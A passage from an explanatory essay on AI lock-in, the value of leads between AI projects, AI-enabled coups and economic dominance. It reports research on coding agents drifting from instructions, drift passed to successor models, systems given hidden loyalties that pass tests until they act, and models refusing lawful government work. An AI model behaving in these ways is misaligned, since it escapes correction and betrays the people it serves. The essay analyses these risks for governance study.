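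Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 stayed reliable across the versions of the test.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they drifted within a single conversation, so loading a fresh copy would have removed the drift. That is mildly encouraging for the AI constitution. But a fresh copy needs a briefing, and if an AI system that has already drifted writes it, the copy may pick up the drift, as the hedge fund models did. Independent briefings therefore seem essential to the scheme.

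How an AI system acquires its goals also seems to matter. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values they already held strongly, such as security and privacy, but resisted drifting away from those values. The agents tended to violate instructions more often as the conversation grew longer. Founders with unusual goals would probably have to train those goals into the AI from the start, because it might not keep following instructions given later.

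Successive models can differ a great deal in their values. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) asked models from six companies to choose between values such as safety, honesty and respect for the user's autonomy. In five of the six families, newer models chose autonomy less often than older ones. In low-stakes scenarios, DeepSeek's oldest model chose autonomy in 18 of 27 usable trials, and its newest in 1 of 35. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also reports shifts between generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama models. These results don't show that values are hard to preserve, since the developers may not have been trying to preserve them, but they do suggest that a successor won't keep its predecessor's values unless somebody makes sure that it does.

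Some values may be harder to preserve than others. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which AI models play people with different values. These values rarely drifted during the conversations (for GPT-4o, in 1.9% of cases by the stricter measure), but the models struggled to preserve moderate value profiles. If AGI had the same weakness, a constitution full of compromises would be harder to preserve than a simple creed.

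### Rulers who don't die, and successors made to order

Rulers could stay in office themselves instead of leaving instructions for an AI system. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train a close imitation of it, in the 1950s. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone. However, copies of a man as suspicious as Stalin might not trust one another. Longer lives would also strengthen the motive to keep power, because a ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would want to keep it out of self-interest, even without an ideology to protect.

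People change their minds as they get older, so a long life doesn't guarantee stable values. MacAskill expects that people may eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could choose to be permanently certain of a religion, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some edits would remove any wish to reverse them, such as choosing to want to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to.

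Even rulers who died could choose what their successors were like. MacAskill thinks most new beings will probably be AI, with preferences that their makers select, and parents may one day be able to select their children's preferences in a similar way. A dictator who controlled these choices could rule without secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime.

The same could happen in a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, companies and parents could unintentionally end it by making sure the next generation shares today's norms.

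### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could make its power permanent even if it has none of this technology when it takes over. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they can stay for another 20, and during those 20 years they find a way to stay for 40 more. If they can keep doing this, they have reached what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build a permanent institution, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass it.

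A group can also entrench more over time. In a later post, *bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that a group might at first secure only its own position and fix particular laws or values later, without ever having a long-term plan. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that gradual entrenchment is also easier to start, because nobody has to commit all of the resources for stability, invent all of the technology or settle all of the goals at the outset.

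Whether a temporary hold on power becomes permanent depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is p₁ in the first period, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of keeping power for n periods is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, ten periods cover about 10,000 years and twenty cover about 10 million.

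| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 10 periods | Chance of lasting 20 periods | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10% every period | 35% | 12% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 74% | 69% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 81% | 81% | 81% |

If a regime's risk of losing power starts at 10% and halves each period, the risks add up to 20%. The chance of ever losing power can't be greater than that total, so the regime has at least an 80% chance of lasting forever. If the risk is instead 10% divided by the number of the period, it still shrinks towards zero, but the total of 10% + 5% + 3.3% + 2.5% and so on grows without limit, and the chance of survival falls towards zero. In general, a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks add up to a finite total and no single period brings certain defeat.

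"Forever" is a very strict test, though. With risks of 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on, the chance of survival drops below half only after about 530 periods, long after the last stars have burned out. Even a constant 10% risk per period leaves a one in eight chance of lasting 10 million years. But a constant risk per period is already a demanding assumption, because each period is twice as long as the last, so the yearly risk has to halve each time. A regime with a constant risk of 1% a year has only a 4% chance of lasting five periods, or 310 years.

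Some risks may never fall below a certain level. Ord has estimated the risk to humanity from natural catastrophes at about 1 in 10,000 this century. A regime that faced only that risk, every century, would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting ten million. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that asteroids and supervolcanoes become global disasters mainly by blocking out the sun for years, and that a civilisation of AI systems could run on nuclear power. MacAskill doesn't put numbers on the risks in his example, and nobody has shown that a real government could reduce its risks this quickly.

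### Would competition keep societies changing?

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control of its own population could still face attack from outside. He suggests this competition might end if the first country to automate science became too strong to challenge, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and committed to staying out of one another's territory, or if settlements in space turned out to be easier to defend than to attack.

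Continued competition could also have a predictable outcome. If the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings always won, they would eventually populate most of the galaxy, regardless of what anyone had chosen. Karnofsky argues that this century would be important even if it led to a world of open-ended change, because people might have secured that openness only by preventing the alternatives.

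The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change their values. He adds that software is immortal, but programmers keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He thinks permanent control would require one power with stable values to take over the world. He believes this could happen only in a very fast takeoff of a kind he has long doubted. Even then, he expects that power to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

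The billion-year limit matters little here, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count stability over millions of years as lock-in. Firms and nations are also imperfect comparisons, because their members keep changing and an AI constitution is designed to avoid that turnover. Software is a closer comparison. Old programs often stop working even though every bit is intact, because the computers and programs around them have changed, and error correction can't fix this. An institution would have to update its AI systems and risk drift, or stop the world from changing.

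Only an institution without serious rivals could safely stop the world from changing, since a country that halted its own technology would fall behind one that didn't. Competition therefore makes drift harder to avoid. The case for permanent lock-in is much stronger with one dominant power than with several, unless defence has enough of an advantage over attack to protect those that fall behind.

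### Why early choices might not wash out

A more general objection is that the effects of almost anything people do now will eventually fade, with human extinction as the one exception. In his essay, MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee that change will continue. A roulette ball, for example, bounces unpredictably before it stops in one slot.

He also thinks extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation at more than 50%. Even if none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect which civilisation lives here. People who think that matters are already judging some civilisations to be better than others, as they would when comparing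 a future led by the United States with one led by China.

This is a good answer to the claim that the effects of early decisions must all fade, but it leaves open whether those effects are predictable and whether the starting point matters. A nudge has a permanent effect on where the roulette ball stops, but nobody can predict which slot that will be. And if the landscape has only one deep valley, every ball settles there, wherever it started. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for this possibility. Societies that think hard enough about ethics might all reach similar conclusions, and different starting values would then last only where someone had prevented people from thinking further.

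MacAskill estimates that, in expectation, about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century. Very different beliefs fit this estimate. For example, there could be a one in three chance that the century settles everything and a two in three chance that it settles nothing, or the century could be certain to settle a third. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI, so those causes would have to account for more than a sixth of today's variance. The estimate is a judgement, and other people could reasonably put it much higher or lower.

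### Would anyone choose to do it?

A group that could make its power permanent might choose not to. But Karnofsky's reply to this objection implies that even a small chance adds up over time. If the chance of entering a stable state were 1% per century, the chance of lock-in within 10,000 years would be 63%. This is a reason to expect lock-in at some point, but it doesn't show that the first few years after AGI are especially important.

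Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give other reasons that apply more directly to an intelligence explosion. If AI makes wars and shifts of power happen many times faster, even people who only want to live out their lives safely will need much more stable institutions than today's. Once they have set up the monitoring and enforcement, making the arrangement last far longer might take little extra effort. Groups that disagree about almost everything might also agree to permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Motives like these seem common enough that lock-in wouldn't require a leader like Stalin, although a weapons ban would still leave most of the future open.

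How much becomes permanent would depend on who is in charge. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill said that a person with total power would be less likely to reflect on their values in a good way, because reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. He prefers institutions that protect debate and a variety of values until people better understand what they want. Hanson thinks this could backfire, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition between values, or to hold back change while people deliberate, would also be strong enough to impose its own values.

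## Who controls the leading AI project

A company or government programme that builds superintelligence before its rivals might become powerful enough to impose its values on everyone. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate everyone else a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a project gains this advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how fast the field is moving. Control of the resulting power would depend on who gives the orders inside the project and who can overrule them.

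### What a lead is worth

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. If the nearest rival is a few months behind and the takeoff lasts a few weeks, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, a few months hardly matter, and many projects go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either result.

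Suppose that capability doubles every d weeks, and that a rival follows the leader along the same path L weeks later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). A lead of 13 weeks, or about three months, gives these results:

| Time for capability to double | How far ahead a 13-week lead puts the leader |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.4 times |
| 13 weeks | 2 times |
| 4 weeks | 9.5 times |
| 2 weeks | 91 times |
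| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective training compute was growing more than 30-fold a year in early 2025. This measure counts better algorithms and refinements made after training as if they were extra chips. At that rate, a three-month lead means having about 2.3 times as much effective compute. If the same growth happened ten times as fast, a three-month lead would mean having about 5,000 times as much.

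The formula holds only while both projects are still improving. Suppose capability doubles every week but hits a ceiling after ten doublings. The leader reaches the ceiling in week 10, about 1,000 times ahead of a rival that doesn't start until week 13. The rival reaches it in week 23, so the leader is alone at the ceiling for 13 weeks, the length of its original lead. Its advantage lasts beyond that only if it uses those weeks to do something the rival can't undo.

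Bostrom expected the gap to widen after what he calls the crossover, when a project's own AI starts to contribute more to its progress than the outside world does. He thought this could produce a decisive advantage even without a fast takeoff. But before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of his book, that the rest of the world must be improving about as fast as the project during that period.

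A project that became thousands of times more capable would not necessarily rule the world. In the same discussion, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest share of world output if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, and would be smaller than the world's militaries if it rose 1,000-fold. He thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets by force than the company was to seize theirs. But he allowed for one exception. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of its value and hardly anyone had seen the change coming. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so they would need a smaller rise in productivity to reach the same share of world output.

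A smaller lead might be enough in a war. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example. The American-led coalition beat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The Gulf War is good evidence about battles, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped well short of Baghdad. A leader facing a nuclear-armed rival would also have to be able to stop its missiles, and the rival might attack the leader's data centres before then.

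Kokotajlo (2019) made a similar argument about slower takeoffs in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He imagined something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of three years at the slower speed, or about four months at the faster one, would cover as much technological progress as thirty years did in the original, which he thought had been enough for one country to dominate others. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

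### Diminishing returns, copying and chips

In Ord's growth equation, a rival that does all its own research stays the same number of weeks behind the leader forever. How much more capable that makes the leader depends on the exponent r, which sets how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. If r is 1, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If r is one half, because each improvement makes the next one much harder, a 13-week lead makes the leader 1.8 times as capable as its rival after a year of work from scratch, but only 1.05 times as capable after ten years. If r is 2, the same lead makes the leader twice as capable 13 weeks before its modeled capability becomes infinite, and 14 times as capable one week before. So an early lead gives a lasting advantage in capability only if returns don't diminish too quickly.

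If rivals can copy each advance within four weeks, the leader is never more than four weeks ahead. With weekly doublings, a four-week lead is a factor of 16, while a 13-week lead is a factor of about 8,000. According to a summary of Kokotajlo's argument, a leader can preserve its lead by keeping its innovations secret, but the argument fails if AI also makes secrets leak ten times faster.

One way to copy a model is distillation, training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The American think tank SCSP describes large-scale distillation in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). Anthropic alleges that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. One of them, MiniMax, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within a day of that version's release.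 SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and that test scores can't separate these from gains from copying.

That uncertainty matters for predicting a takeoff. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. If the American part is large, the present gap understates how far ahead an American company could get by keeping its best model to itself, because competitors couldn't query the model to distil it, though spies could still steal it.

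Limits on computing power slow the leader because experiments need computation. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson note that training a system from scratch takes months and that testing new algorithms often needs a lot of computation, though they find possible ways around both obstacles. A project that couldn't get around these obstacles would never reach weekly doublings.

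But a shortage of chips can hurt the follower more. Avi Parrack, also writing for Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more AI researchers, so the follower may progress more slowly than the leader did. If the leader doubles its capability ten times while its rival doubles its own five times, the ratio between them grows 32-fold, however small the initial lead.

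### The gaps in 2026

The leading American companies are close together. In the Chinese-language article *Why Are US Large Models Ahead Again?*, Qi (2026) reports recent scores on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The order changes often. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind two Chinese companies.

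Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, allows a rough estimate of a lead in time. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, so a 2-point gap corresponds to about a month. In late May, OpenAI's best model was about 3 points ahead of the best from Google and Anthropic, a lead of about a month and a half. The margins of error overlap, so OpenAI may have had no lead.

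Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged the frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. More recently, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

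| Who is behind | By how much | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic, behind OpenAI | about 1.5 months | May 2026 | calculated from Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models, behind closed ones | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
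| Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 months on average | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |

These figures differ partly because people define the gap differently. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's score rarely matches an earlier model's exactly. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can compare the follower with the model scoring just above it or just below it, or fit a smooth curve through the scores. The gap also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a new model. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and had fallen another 29 days behind a month later.

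The choice of tests matters even more. In late October, Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, software engineering and scientific tasks to its tests, along with more questions that developers can't see in advance. Qi reports that the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version and twelfth under the new one, where it scored 47 points and the leader scored 65. He thinks the new tests are closer to what matters. An average can hide such differences. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% in April, the same month that CAISI found a lag of eight months.

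These measurements compare models the public can use. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. A public lead of three to eight months corresponds to a factor of only about 2 to 10 at the rate of growth in early 2025. There is no sign of a decisive advantage in anyone's public models today, but a gap of the same length could become decisive if progress became much faster and the follower couldn't copy the leader.

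### Seizing power from inside

Even if a country had a decisive lead, the people who built its technology would not necessarily gain power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. In the 2014 discussion, Grace thought the country could plausibly have used them to dominate the world, but noted that any small group involved would have found this hard. Such a group would have needed pilots, ground crews, and an army willing to follow it.

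Advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally requires. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use it to take over a country, including an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen, which could be combined.

A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. This would be easiest to prevent while people still held those jobs. Legislators could require military AI to obey the law rather than any individual, and officers could refuse to install a system that didn't. After the replacement, the people who might have refused would have lost their positions, and anyone trying to reinstate them would have to overcome the AI systems.

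Someone inside an AI company could also give its systems a hidden loyalty. The systems would pass their tests and work normally for other customers, including armies, until they had a chance to act on that loyalty. Outside auditors have the best chance of finding it during development, when they can examine the training records and compare several versions of a model. Once a government depends on the system, removing it could mean shutting down much of the government's administration or defence. The system might also be helping to build and inspect its successors, so the loyalty could spread to them.

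The remaining route requires no change to the AI. A few senior people could keep the best system for themselves and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power over everyone else. Early on, the company could prevent this by giving several independent groups the same access and recording who uses the system for what. But after 13 weeks of sole use, by the same formula as before, the insiders could be thousands of times ahead of any investigator who has to rely on public models. Sharing access at that point would give the other groups the same tools, but the insiders would keep the money, allies and secrets they had already gained.

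Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies make and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best models. They want governments to oversee the leading projects and to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. Someone with authority has to apply these measures, which is another reason to start before that authority is in doubt.

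This argument is about future systems, and parts of it assume things nobody can yet do. Robots can't replace an army today, so the route that relies on them also depends on an industrial explosion or something like it. A plotter would also need a solution to the alignment problem. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's third route seems to need the fewest new inventions, because companies already use models internally before releasing them.

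AI could also be a safeguard if developers trained it to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier might. But someone has to decide when it should refuse. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, Davidson argues that such choices will affect how power is distributed, and even whether the rule of law survives. An AI system that refused too readily could stop an elected government from doing its job, while one that deferred to whoever wrote its rules would shift control to them.

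### One project or several

Some people want the United States or a group of allies to combine their AGI efforts in one project. Aschenbrenner expects the American government to end up running one. A single project could stop to fix a safety problem without a domestic rival overtaking it. It would also have fewer buildings and networks to protect from spies, and overseers would have only one organisation to inspect.

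The main argument against centralising development in one project is that it would make all three kinds of takeover easier. With several companies, a general or executive who had captured one project would face others with AI nearly as good. Engineers at each company could test the others' models, and governments could buy from more than one supplier. Hadshar and Davidson judged in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that centralisation would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure how it would affect the race with China or the theft of secrets. For instance, a big government project might alarm China into moving faster, which could cancel out the benefit of reduced racing at home.

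Merging the American companies would also widen the leader's lead over its nearest independent rival. While they are separate, that rival is perhaps a month and a half behind. If they all merged, the nearest rival would be a Chinese project perhaps seven months behind. If capability doubled every four weeks, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of about 3 to about 180. Someone who trusts the merged project more than its Chinese rival may see this as a reason to merge, but it is also a reason to worry about who would run the merged project.

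Keeping the companies separate is less of a safeguard if takeoff is fast enough. With weekly doublings, even a six-week lead is a 64-fold advantage, so one project could come to dominate the others without a merger. The projects could also all depend on the same chip factories or cloud company. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want democratic countries to divide data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, and to keep the best AI available to many parties. A single project could provide some of the same protection if several countries or institutions agreed to share control of it.

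In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This compromise would allow competition early on and end the race just before the most dangerous stage. However, the charter names nobody outside the company to enforce the promise, and two rivals might each believe they were ahead.

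The case for several projects seems stronger than the case for one, as long as their models stay close enough in capability for each to check the others and no project is so careless that its model is stolen or a misaligned model escapes. If the best-protected project has a long lead and the others are easy to steal from, the result might combine the disadvantages of having one project with those of having several.

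### Boards, governments and outside evaluators

Company boards have legal authority over the people who run today's leading projects, but they can't always use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees might also threaten to leave in order to protect a company from its chief executive. Such threats work only because the company needs its employees, so they will be less effective as AI does more of the work.

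OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and gave a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At first, nearly all the same people sat on both boards, which made the nonprofit a weak independent check. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Both arrangements make it possible to replace a bad leader if the directors or trustees learn of the problem in time and the staff accept their decision.

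Governments can use more force, as Christiano's remark about confiscation implies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Restricting sales does little to constrain a company that keeps its best model for internal use. In the United States, Congress has passed none of the three main bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

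An American president could still use older powers, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to put defence orders ahead of a company's other work. Courts can limit such powers, but they need time. President Truman seized the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had acted unlawfully. That was very quick for a court, but if AI capability doubled every week, it would rise more than 200-fold in the same period.

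State control also brings back the risk that the state's own leaders will stage a coup. Stefan Torges argues in an essay for Forethought that governments will use advanced AI in military, intelligence and police work, where their powers already face the fewest checks. AI companies can't enforce limits on these uses, and legislators mostly can't see them. Torges wants new laws, AI systems that follow published rules designed for government use, and more oversight of each branch of government by the others.

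Anthropic and OpenAI have recently begun letting outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed area of work and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

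Embedding evaluators in a company improves on testing a model shortly before its release, because they could notice that the company was reserving a much stronger system for a few executives or had dropped its usual checks. But they can notice only what they have access to. Even six people with full access might miss a hidden loyalty, and an evaluator with a narrow assignment would be more likely to miss it. Redactions like those in METR's October assessment also make it hard for anyone else to judge the evaluators' conclusions. A 13-week delay in publishing a warning could last as long as a typical lead.

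Unlike METR, bank examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change its practices, and can close it if necessary. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic gives it access voluntarily. The draft SAFE AI Act would make access for government evaluators compulsory.

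## How the economic gains could be divided between countries and between people

A country that leads in AI might dominate the others without a war or a coup, if its economy grew much larger than all of theirs put together. Something similar could happen between people. If machines did nearly all the work, their owners would receive nearly all the income, and people who owned little would have no obvious way to catch up. Governments could share the gains in either case, but a later government could take them back.

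### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both grew 3% or 30% a year for a century, the American economy would still be about eight times as large. As long as countries grow exponentially at the same rate, each keeps its share of world output.

Under superexponential growth, by contrast, an economy that is ahead by a fixed amount of time becomes larger and larger relative to the follower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a toy example in which one economy has size exp(t²) at time t and the other is one unit of time ahead, with size exp((t+1)²). The leader is exp(2t+1) times as large as the follower, which is about 2.7 times at t = 0, 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. The follower always reaches the leader's size one unit of time later, but the ratio between them increases because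 the growth rate keeps rising.

Growth might accelerate like this in an industrial explosion because companies could reinvest their profits in robot workers as well as factories, and the extra workers would produce more output to reinvest.

Davidson models this process in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), using the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t). Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01 and two economies start at 2 and 1, they begin by growing 2% and 1% a year:

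| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

By year 49 the larger economy is growing 100% a year, and one year later the equation gives it infinite output. Something would stop this growth before then, so the final gap between the economies depends on how fast growth can get. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all output. He finds it plausible that mature technology could double output in weeks.

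### Could the rest of the world keep up?

The equation treats each country as if it produced everything itself. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would form an economy three times as large, which would grow faster according to the same equation. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

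The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might produce more than half alone if it leads on AI, and compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share can't rise eightfold because it is already 25%, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73% of the total, close to Davidson's figure of 70%.

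But Britain's lead didn't last. Other countries adopted its methods, and by 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel than Britain. German steelmakers relied heavily on a process for removing phosphorus from iron that two British cousins had developed in the 1870s.

Breaking off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and without them the United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it still would afterwards. It would make up the loss in about 19 months if output doubled every year, and in 11 days if output doubled every week. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the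 threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

This reply assumes that everyone loses in the same proportion. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output, and a break in trade cuts American output to a third of its previous level but everyone else's only to a half. American output would then only equal the rest of the world's, and the United States would have lost the advantage it meant to exploit.

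Davidson takes copying, or technological diffusion, most seriously. Imitating an invention is usually easier than coming up with it, which helped Japan, South Korea and China grow much faster than the United States for decades. Competitors can buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works. Even announcing an invention can help them. When OpenAI presented o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation to answer. Davidson thinks this made it much easier for others to build similar models.

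Production would probably spread too. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and AI companies would need them to make anything physical. Davidson expects, for instance, that American AI would direct workers in German factories to build the first generation of advanced robots, which would then build their successors in Germany. If one American company had a monopoly on the best AI, it could charge enough to keep most of the profit. If several companies competed, the German firms might keep it. In either case, the German government could tax the economic activity on its territory.

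To prevent this, the American government would have to block some of its companies' most profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run, and Chinese companies might make the sales instead. Davidson suggests two groups that might block them anyway. One is a small group that had seized power and ran the economy through obedient AI. The other is an alliance of democracies that wanted to leave authoritarian countries behind, perhaps by extending existing export controls on AI chips.

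Members of such an alliance might worry that some of them would be excluded later. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, that AI might enable its members to make binding promises, and that some people would take the risk. A single country would face less of this risk, because its government could stop half the economy from breaking away.

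He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. It might then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Without such an effort, its lead may be large but temporary, as Britain's was.

### Would a short head start be enough?

If progress were fast enough, the leader might not have to block anything. At a hundred times today's pace, its technology would advance by fifty years of ordinary progress in six months. Foreign engineers could buy its latest robot and take it apart, but at human speed they would need months or years to learn how to make one. By then the design would be decades out of date. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would be doing the research and fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

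This argument assumes that the followers don't have similar AI. If German companies can rent nearly the best models from competing American firms, AI speeds up their copying as well as the Americans' inventing, and copiers have a finished product to study from the start. Followers would also get another chance to catch up if AI software stopped improving quickly while the industrial explosion still had years to go.

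The leading country has to turn its head start into factories and robots before the head start runs out. A country with a quarter of the world's productive capacity must triple that capacity to match the rest of the world combined, even if no other country grows. Doing so in six months would require a doubling time of under four months. Davidson estimates that capacity would double once a year just after AGI, which would raise the country's share from 25% to only 32% in six months. He thinks faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved enormously when the industrial explosion begins.

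The same arithmetic applies to a single company. Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. If it doubled every year, that would take more than eight years, and competitors would probably have caught up in AI long before then. A company would be better than a country at refusing trades that helped its rivals. But it would have to persuade a government not to intervene as it acquired enough industry to equip an army.

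### Economists' doubts about explosive growth

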